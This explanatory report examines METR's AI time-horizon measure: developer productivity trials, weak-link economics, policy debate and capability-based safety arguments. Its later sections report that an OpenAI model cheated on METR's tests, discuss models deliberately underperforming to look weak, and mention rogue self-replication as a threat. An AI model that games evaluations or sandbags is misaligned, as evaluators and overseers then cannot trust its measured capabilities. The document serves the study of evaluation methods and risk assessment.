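| 4 hours | 62% | 75 minutes | 1.6× |
| 8 hours | 73% | 62 minutes | 1.9× |
| 32 hours | 88% | 44 minutes | 2.7× |
| No limit | 100% | 30 minutes | 4× |

A sixteenfold increase in the horizon only doubles how fast the person completes these tasks. The person could gain more by also delegating longer tasks, if those take proportionally less time to check.

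### Trials with software developers

METR directly measured AI's effect on the speed of experienced open-source developers in a randomized trial, using data from February to June 2025. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The best public models at the time had 50% horizons of one to two hours, so models that could do some fairly long tasks by themselves still slowed these developers down.

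METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). Taking 4% less time is equivalent to an uplift of 1.04, the low figure the AI Futures Project considered for its August forecast.

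METR doesn't trust these estimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

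Leaving even a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks for which AI makes no difference and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total by 47%, from 38 hours to 20. If the developer leaves the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR thinks the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but in this example one task accounts for the whole saving.

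METR believes the true speed-up was larger than the one it measured, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) more firmly describes the effect of recent models as "material acceleration". The direction seems right, because the returning developers' ratio of time with AI to time without it fell from 1.19 to 0.82, an improvement by a factor of about 1.5. The best horizon had meanwhile risen to about five hours, but the two rates of growth can't be compared closely because there were only ten returning developers and the intervals are so wide.

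Asking people how much AI helps them avoids the selection problem but introduces others. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR expects the gain in speed to overstate the gain in value. For example, a person might use AI to make a chart in one hour that would otherwise have taken three, even though the chart was never worth three hours of work.

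Respondents estimated that AI multiplied value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate is hard to reconcile with the trial, which found a slowdown at about that time, although the two covered different people and measured different things. If the answers are accurate, the gain from AI (the multiple minus one) roughly tripled in a year, while the best 50% horizon grew from about one hour to about 12.

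### Comparing one model with another

METR's newest study design compares people using different AI models, so no one has to work without AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

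Because METR set the task, developers couldn't hold back the work that AI would help with most. The speed-up is also close to what the horizon trend suggests, since the horizon slightly more than doubles in four months at METR's latest doubling time. But the pilot covered only one task, with a result that a program can measure. Gains from optimizing a script also tend to shrink as the hours pass. If the Opus 4.6 group made little progress after the fifth hour, a slightly better result from Fable 5 would be enough to save several hours.

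The result was very different in ordinary work. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used this interruption to compare the same developers with and without the stronger model. The study followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and used 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5 as a control group. It measured the share of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that developers merged into a project within seven days.

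Access to Fable 5 raised this share by only 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3, although Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by about 11 points on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Its users didn't slow down when access was suspended. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Once access returned, only 27% of their pull requests named Fable 5, compared with 82% in the first three days after its release.

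The share of pull requests that were merged had little room to rise, because in the first weeks of the study Fable 5's future users were already merging 93% of theirs within a week. In a sample of about 2,000, developers had merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval, so a merge mainly shows that the developer considered the work finished.

The number of merged changes per week has no such ceiling, and Hua measured it around six other model upgrades. Developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more changes than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This makes a large immediate increase in merged changes unlikely, though each change could have taken less time or been worth more.

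Hua suspects that developers mostly delegate tasks the older model can already do. The delegation formula shows why a better model would then make little difference. If the old model succeeds on 95% of the tasks people give it, even a perfect one can save at most another 5% of the time those tasks take by hand. Developers would have to delegate harder work to save more time. Hua found no sign that they delegated harder work in the week after an upgrade, but a week may be too short to learn what a new model can do.

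Some evidence suggests that gains are also slow in other office work. Hua cites an experiment with consulting, data analysis and management tasks in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed by about 8%. By comparison, the time horizon more than triples in a year, even at the original doubling time of seven months.

### Weak links

Doing one kind of work much faster raises total output only as far as the remaining work allows. The economist Charles Jones illustrates this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026). A rubber seal failed, and the quality of the other parts could not make up for it.

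*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this idea into a task-based model of the US economy. In the model, every task is essential, and unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Tasks are weak links if $\sigma$ is below 1.

A researcher who divides the week between coding and other work makes a simple example. In a July note, METR (2026) gives the researcher's uplift as:

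$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of time that went into coding before AI, and $g$ is how many times as much code an hour of coding now produces. The formula assumes that the researcher redistributes the saved time as well as possible. If coding originally took half of the week, the uplift is:

| Speed-up in coding | Fixed proportions ($\sigma = 0$) | Weak links ($\sigma = 0.5$) | Easier substitution ($\sigma = 1$) |
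|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| 10× | 1.8× | 2.3× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 2× | 3.3× | 10× |
| No limit | 2× | 4× | no limit |

The value of $\sigma$ hardly matters while the speed-up is small, so modest speed-ups provide little evidence about whether very large ones will run into a bottleneck. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to economists' view that weak links are a serious constraint.

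The formula can also turn a figure for code output into an estimate of uplift. METR's *Notas de investigación*, an index of its research notes, summarizes an argument by Thomas Kwa based on an Anthropic figure that contributors there merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone.

If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and coding originally took half of the researcher's week, an eightfold increase in code implies that an hour of coding produces about 23 times as much as before. The researcher then spends 17% of the week on coding, and the uplift is 2.7. If coding originally took a quarter of the week, the uplift is 1.6. Both results assume that the additional code is as useful as the old, which is doubtful if agents write longer programs than people would.

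Weak links limit the gains even more for the economy as a whole. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, and if $\sigma$ is 0.5, making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by only about 2%. METR tests mainly software tasks, so this calculation gives a rough idea of how much a very long horizon would add to GDP if agents' skills didn't extend to other work. It leaves out the possibility that abundant software would help automate other tasks, including AI research, and most of the case for large effects depends on that possibility.

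### What OpenAI's agent-workdays count

OpenAI reported in September that its research organization was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human work. By October the figure was 5.7. These figures do not necessarily mean that each person gained the output of three, and then nearly six, additional researchers.

OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up how long all its agents run, including those started by other agents, and dividing by eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of running time, spread over agents that often work at once.

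Running time is an input, and it can rise without any increase in output. A task that one agent completes in an hour adds one hour to the total, but if that agent hands the task to four others that each need three hours, the same result adds at least 12. Failed attempts count as much as successful ones, and a faster model lowers the total for the same work. An agent's hour also isn't comparable to a person's, because agents usually work faster.

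OpenAI doesn't expect research to speed up in proportion. It warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and that computing power limits how many experiments they can run. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a good deal since 2025.

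An incident that month suggests that computing power is scarce. Security restrictions cut the number of processors running training experiments with the company's Astra model by 59% in one week, but researchers used more processors for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. In such a company, an agent that prepares experiments faster may mainly lengthen the queue, unless it also helps researchers choose better experiments or run them with less computing power.

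METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence that bottlenecks have not stopped AI from speeding up research. METR estimated that the company's recent progress was about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

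The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. It also measures research output by benchmark results on clearly defined tasks, where progress is probably fastest. Still, unlike agent-workdays, it measures a result of research.

### Output and employment in the whole economy

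Estimates of AI's effect on productivity across the whole economy are much smaller than the growth in time horizons. Jones and Tonetti cite Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it) over the next decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, these estimates add up to gains of less than 1% and about 7%. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow more than 100,000-fold in the same period.

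Jones and Tonetti look further ahead with two simulations. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. They call their numbers preliminary, and the automation history they use is partly guesswork because they asked ChatGPT which tasks industries had automated in each year.

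Employment is harder to predict than output, because it also depends on how much more people buy when a product becomes cheaper. Suppose AI makes everyone in an industry 2.7 times as productive and prices fall in proportion. If each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1%, the industry needs as many workers as before. If sales respond only half as strongly, it needs about 40% fewer, and if they respond one and a half times as strongly, it needs about 65% more. A longer horizon could therefore be followed by layoffs in one industry and hiring in another, even if agents were equally good at the work in both.

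Delay is one explanation for why output has not kept pace with time horizons. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links that limit output. Until then, each newly automated task adds a little to output, and people move to the tasks that remain. Firms also need time to learn what to delegate and to find cheaper ways to check the delegated work.

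Computing is a precedent. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's estimate that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. That increase in power is between 26 and 27 doublings, slightly more than the time horizon would go through by 2040 if it doubled every seven months.

Computers and other machines can contribute a lot to growth even when its rate stays steady. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of productivity growth in US private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. They attribute this to machines improving quickly and people slowly, so that each task began to benefit from the faster rate once firms automated it. AI could similarly keep growth near 2% when it would otherwise have fallen, and the growth rate alone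 wouldn't show this.

The other explanation is that the horizon has little effect on output. An agent might go from day-long to month-long software projects without getting any better at the work that holds most organizations back, such as deciding what to make, winning customers' trust or moving goods. In the labour-market survey by Mertens and colleagues, success hardly depended on task length. If that holds for most jobs, longer horizons could add little to output even after many years.

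Aggregate figures can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict little visible effect for now. Evidence from individual workers favours delay for software and AI research. METR's trials and its Anthropic assessment suggest that better models make people in these fields faster, though Hua's results show that finished work need not follow immediately. Irrelevance seems more plausible for jobs in which a task's length does little to predict whether an agent will succeed.

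Weak links may also bring the harms of AI forward while they delay its benefits. Jones points out that damaging a single link can be very harmful. Someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if that AI had barely raised GDP.

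## How the number entered policy and public debate

Kwa and colleagues limited their result to software and research tasks, but many of the people who first shared the graph on social media applied it to tasks in general. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to this in *The latest AI scaling graph*, writing that none of the posts he had seen considered that software might be a special case. He suspected that it was, because developers can more easily produce extra training data for programming than for many other fields.

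Other readers misunderstood what a 50% horizon means. Natural20, a newsletter about AI, said that Claude Opus 4.5 could "reliably" complete tasks that take experts more than five hours. METR's 80% horizon for that model was about 27 minutes, so if "reliably" means four times out of five, the newsletter's figure was more than ten times too high. The newsletter then gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14.5 hours, presumably METR's figure from before its March 2026 correction, and described this as nearly two working days of expert labour replaced in a single session.

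METR's staff have tried to correct such readings. Sydney Von Arx, a member of its technical staff, told MIT Technology Review that people were reading too much into the graph in "a bunch of ways". The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Von Arx and lists several misunderstandings. He concludes that AI's future will probably be more chaotic than sceptics believe but less economically important than most enthusiasts predict. When METR extended the graph in November 2026, MIT Technology Review again explained how people had misread the original.

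*Against the METR graph*, a critique published by Transformer, puts more of the blame on the research. It argues that the graph spread because it made a story people already accepted look rigorous. It also calls METR's baseliners a small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. The complaint about the sample is partly right, since the baseliners were unusually well educated, but later reanalyses changed the trend very little. The complaint about why the graph spread could be right even if METR's measurements were perfect, because most people who shared the graph couldn't check them.

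### Moore's law and the Keeling Curve

Newspapers compared METR's graph with Moore's law. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) begins with Gordon Moore, who noticed that the density of components on a computer chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that this would continue. The article calls the graph an obsession throughout the AI industry. Nguyen and Fithian, who attribute the comparison to The New York Times, suspect that the graph has helped persuade people that investments in AI will pay off.

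Anyone who extends METR's trend line is extrapolating a pattern in past data, as Moore did. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's graph does not show a physical quantity. Anyone with the right equipment can count the components on a chip and get the same answer, but METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR changed its task suite.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, Jacob Steinhardt compared METR's time-horizon graph in 2026 to the Keeling Curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that Charles David Keeling began on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. The curve showed that the concentration was rising quickly and gave governments something to plan around. Steinhardt thinks METR's graph could do the same for the risks of AI.

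Steinhardt's comparison with the Keeling Curve is more ambitious than the comparison with Moore's law, because it gives the graph a role in deciding what governments should do. The Keeling Curve could have that role partly because scientists can estimate how much warming a given concentration of carbon dioxide will cause. There is no comparable estimate of how much harm would follow from a horizon of 100 hours. Keeling's method also works as well at 420 parts per million as it did at 315, whereas METR needs new and longer tasks each time the old ones become too easy for the best agents. The comparison therefore describes METR's graph less well than it describes what a good public measure of AI risk would do.

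### Advocates and officials

Proposals to slow down AI development became front-page news in the United States in the summer of 2026. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's graph had already helped start calls for a slowdown, including from Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, and Senator Bernie Sanders. It is hard to say how much the graph contributed. Bengio had signed a public call for a six-month pause in March 2023, two years before METR published the graph, so it can only have strengthened a view he already held. A rising line measured in a familiar unit is probably more useful for convincing other people than for forming an expert's own opinion.

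METR also has direct contact with governments. According to its website, it belongs to a consortium run by NIST, the US standards agency, and to California's cybersecurity task force. It is a partner of the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. On 30 September 2026, its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate. According to METR's *Updates* page, the testimony concerned a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and similar risks across the industry. It was therefore mainly about how agents behave, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

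Advice to policymakers about the graph tends to favour the trend over individual numbers. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argues that it doesn't matter whether a model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16, and that policymakers should watch the slope. This is sensible for a government planning several years ahead, because that difference would move the date of any later milestone by less than half a doubling time. It is less helpful to an official deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

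### A short horizon as evidence of safety

METR used a horizon for this second purpose when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. It considered several ways in which the model might cause a catastrophe. One was automating AI research, and another was rogue replication, in which an AI copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control. The argument that GPT-5 was unlikely to do either goes roughly as follows:

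1. To carry out the threat, an AI would need to complete long and difficult technical projects without help.
2. An AI that could do this would also succeed on long tasks in METR's suite.
3. GPT-5's 50% horizon was a little over two hours, far too short for such projects.
4. The test results were not misleading.
5. GPT-5 was therefore unlikely to be capable of carrying out the threat.

The fourth step needs separate evidence, because a model that deliberately did badly on the tests would get a short horizon however capable it was. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" of questions also made METR more confident in the results. METR warned that extending this approach to more capable models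 would take considerable work.

METR had found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose the risks it had assessed. When it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few months later, it relied on that finding and had to show only that the new model was an incremental step. The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and METR found no changes to its design, training incentives or access to tools that mattered for the risk.

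For an argument of this kind, the top of the confidence interval matters more than the estimate. The next table shows how far the top of METR's interval was below one working month (167 hours) for several models. The working month is only an example of a horizon that might be long enough to worry about, and METR did not set it as a limit.

| Model | Top of METR's interval | Doublings short of a working month | Time to cover them at 3.6 months each |
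|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.7 hours | 5.2 | 19 months |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5.8 hours | 4.8 | 17 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 hours | 3.8 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 hours | 1.3 | 5 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 55 hours | 1.6 | 6 months |

GPT-5's margin was so large that nobody had to agree on the exact limit, but the limit mattered a great deal for Opus 4.6. Some forecasters think agents that can consistently complete 80-hour tasks might be able to take on projects of any size, and 66 hours is only about a quarter of a doubling short of 80.

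The 50% level isn't necessarily the right one for judging a threat, either. GPT-5's success curve gives it a 9% chance on a 40-hour task. If failed attempts had no consequences and went unnoticed, ten independent attempts would give a 61% chance of at least one success. The true figure would be lower, since an agent that fails a task once usually fails it again. To automate research, though, an agent would probably need to succeed much more than half the time. A good risk argument would therefore start with the success rate the threat requires, and only then use a horizon.

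### When the tests run out of hard tasks

METR reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview. A task suite can give only a minimum once it has no tasks left that the agent fails. A minimum helps show that AI is becoming more capable, but showing that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous requires a maximum.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR evaluated in June 2026, made this worse by cheating on the tests. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's three estimates of its 50% horizon, which depend on how one scores the attempts in which it cheated:

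| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure | about 11 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The longest is longer than the shortest by at least four and a half doublings, or well over a year of progress at METR's latest doubling time. The spread is so wide partly because only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer.

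None of the three ways of scoring cheating is clearly right for a risk argument. An agent that cheats may be unable to do the task, or it may have found an easier way to get the score. Counting cheating as failure could therefore make a capable model look harmless. Counting it as success treats skill at exploiting a faulty test as skill at the work. Cheating is also a warning about the model's behaviour, but it appears in the time horizon only as a longer or shorter time.

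Longer tasks, such as those in TH2, solve only part of the problem. If GPT-6 Astra can do tasks of about a working week, its horizon is only about two doublings short of a working month. Even a perfect measurement would then not show that the horizon is far too short. METR's argument for GPT-5 depended on the model being weak, so better tests would not make it valid for strong models.

By the spring of 2026, METR was already relying on other evidence. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In its original review, published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Much of that evidence came from a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and for counting a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion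 on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it partly because of its own evaluations and partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field of research.

The lack of public reports is reasonable evidence about a model that many people have been using for months. It can't help with a decision made before a model's release, and it is weak evidence about models that a company uses only internally.

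### A threshold based on the rate of progress

Anthropic's own threshold for automated AI research does not name a task length. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, describes two situations in which a model would cross it. In one, Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. In the other, which the policy calls "dramatic acceleration", both of these conditions hold:

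- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the expected rate, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the wording was unclear. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to nine times as much computing power. Two years' worth of such progress would be equivalent to $9^2$, or 81, times as much.

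This is a much higher bar than doubling the productivity of researchers. If computing power still grew only threefold, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 27. Since 27 is $3^3$, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as usual. Researchers would need to be sped up even more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

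$$\text{speed of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing power}}$$

With the same computing power, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress must speed up two to three times, which means speeding up labour four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that labour would need to speed up about tenfold today. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which is close to this, though METR's research on such surveys gives reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. If Cotra's reasoning is right, Anthropic would cross its threshold only after AI had transformed its researchers' work.

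A threshold of this kind avoids some of the problems with horizons. No one has to specify how long a task an AI must complete before it becomes dangerous. The threshold also uses the slope of a trend, which evaluators generally trust more than the horizon measured for a single model. But whether the slope has changed depends heavily on the period chosen for comparison.

In METR's horizon data, whether progress has sped up enough to meet a threshold depends on the baseline. A doubling time of 3.6 months is 1.9 times as fast as the original seven months, just short of a threshold of two. It is only 1.3 times as fast as the 143 days that Kwa and colleagues found for models from 2024, and it is slower than the 89 days that TH1.1 gave for models since 2024. Changing the set of tasks can also make progress look faster, as the change from TH1 to TH1.1 did.

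### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* came close to testing whether the company had crossed the threshold. Among news sites, Bot Mutiny gives the most detailed account of its methods and figures, in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

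The measured rate of 1.9 times compares the year since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The rate falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR says that earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic may adapt its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

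Outsiders would have had trouble finding the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that a single jump with Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate, could explain the public models alone. The internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7 with an earlier model, and adding the latest internal models raised it to 1.9.

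An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether progress has doubled. Under the policy, however, it is enough that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling and that AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck ahead. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, therefore concluded that Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold already.

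METR's formal position was more cautious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These judgments are consistent because METR treats the threshold as an early warning. A company can reach it, and should then take more precautions, before any of its models is likely to cause a disaster.

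Anthropic's own statements also varied by audience. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of its August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". By early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

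Crossing it would not oblige Anthropic to stop developing more capable models. Under the policy, the company plans to do ambitious research on security, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, test its models for dangerous behaviour and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as making a strong argument that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it can't commit to these measures unless its competitors adopt them too.

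### What readers were not allowed to see

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but most of the evidence behind them is missing. Its table of important evidence marks what it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz reports that the missing material includes Anthropic's data on possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take METR's word that there were no obvious ones. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes its absence more serious, because another expert might have read the same data differently.

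The redactions in the GPT-5 evaluation had mattered much less. Lucas Sato, answering readers' questions on the forum LessWrong, said they covered details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report METR had shared with OpenAI. None affected METR's conclusions. Readers could also see the central evidence, a time horizon of a little over two hours on a task suite whose general design was public.

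The difference comes partly from what METR was measuring. An evaluator can test a released model from outside and publish the result, but to find out whether a company's research is accelerating, it has to see unreleased models and internal plans. Competitors would want to see these too, so Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the information could speed up other developers, is believable. But this also lets Anthropic, which might have to act on the threshold, decide how much of the evidence the public sees. Mowshowitz, who was glad that Anthropic had allowed the assessment at all, thinks Congress should subpoena the full version.

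Some caveats disappeared as the news spread. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states in its one-sentence summary that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary omits that METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks and could be as low as 1.3 times. Kwa and colleagues' restriction to software tasks had disappeared in a similar way a year and a half earlier.

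### Other numbers for limits and public reporting

The measures that AI companies proposed for public use in late 2026 do not include a time horizon. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests publishing how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations check such figures from inside the company. These measures describe what happens in a laboratory rather than what one model can do in a test, which is what a horizon describes.

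OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. Unlike measuring a time horizon, measuring the loss doesn't require evaluators to build ever longer tasks or pay people to attempt them.

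Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed work on shared measures, but considers loss a flawed basis for a limit because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Companies could stay under a limit on loss and put more effort into reinforcement learning instead. METR's time horizon does reflect reinforcement learning, because METR tests the finished agent. A regulator who preferred loss would still need some test of finished agents to decide where to set the limits.

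## Where the readings of the same number conflict

Suppose METR reports that a new model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. An evaluator, a forecaster, an economist and a policymaker could all accept this result and still draw conflicting conclusions, because each adds assumptions that aren't part of the measurement.

### Four readings of 16 hours

The evaluator assumes the least, and reads the result only as a statement about tasks like METR's. Nguyen and Fithian explain that even this reading assumes that METR's suite resembles a random draw from a wider population of such tasks, that the human times are right, and that success falls steadily with task length. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AIs can replace with a 50% success rate. Although this wording is careful, an economist could easily take "replace" as a claim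 about jobs.

A forecaster treats the 16 hours as a starting point. The online essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* took tenfold annual growth as a sign that AGI might be about three years away (the median estimate), although it expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. If the horizon kept growing tenfold a year, 16 hours would become 160 hours after one year and 16,000 hours, or eight working years, after three. To predict a date for AGI from this, the forecaster must assume how long the growth will last and what horizon AGI would require.

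An economist wants to know how much work the agent could take over. If its success curve were as steep as GPT-5's, it would complete about 91% of one-hour tasks but only 32% of 40-hour tasks, so the answer depends on how long a job's tasks are. The economist also has to assume that a curve measured on software tasks applies to the job, and that briefing the agent and checking its work don't use up the time saved.

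A policymaker could find the same result reassuring or alarming. Sixteen hours is about a tenth of a working month, so a regulator worried about months-long projects might let the company release the model, while one worried about a cyberattack that would take an expert two days might not. Both have to make assumptions about how long the dangerous project would take a person and how often an agent would have to succeed at it. They also have to assume the model didn't deliberately do badly on the tests.

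### Differences of meaning and disagreements about fact

Some conflicts between these readings disappear once people state their premises, while others require new evidence. Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for judging whether a horizon is valid helps to separate them. It asks:

- whether the tasks represent real ones
- whether one ability per agent and one difficulty per task describe the results well
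- whether human time means the same thing for every task, and whether evaluators measure it well
- whether human time predicts success
- whether equal differences between horizons mean the same thing everywhere on the scale.

Much of the published criticism concerns the tasks, the assumption of a single ability, or the human completion times. The checklist doesn't cover how reliable an agent has to be or whether people use it, because even a perfectly valid horizon would leave both questions open.

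The conflict over reliability is mostly about what the number means. An evaluator who reports 16 hours and an employer who expects three may be reading the same success curve at different success rates. The table converts the 16-hour agent's 50% horizon to stricter success rates, using METR's success curve with GPT-5's slope. It also shows how long the same tasks would take people who already know the project, based on METR's finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

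| Required success rate | Horizon in a newcomer's time | Horizon in a maintainer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 53 minutes to 3.2 hours |
| 80% | 2.9 hours | 10 to 35 minutes |
| 95% | 26 minutes | 1 to 5 minutes |

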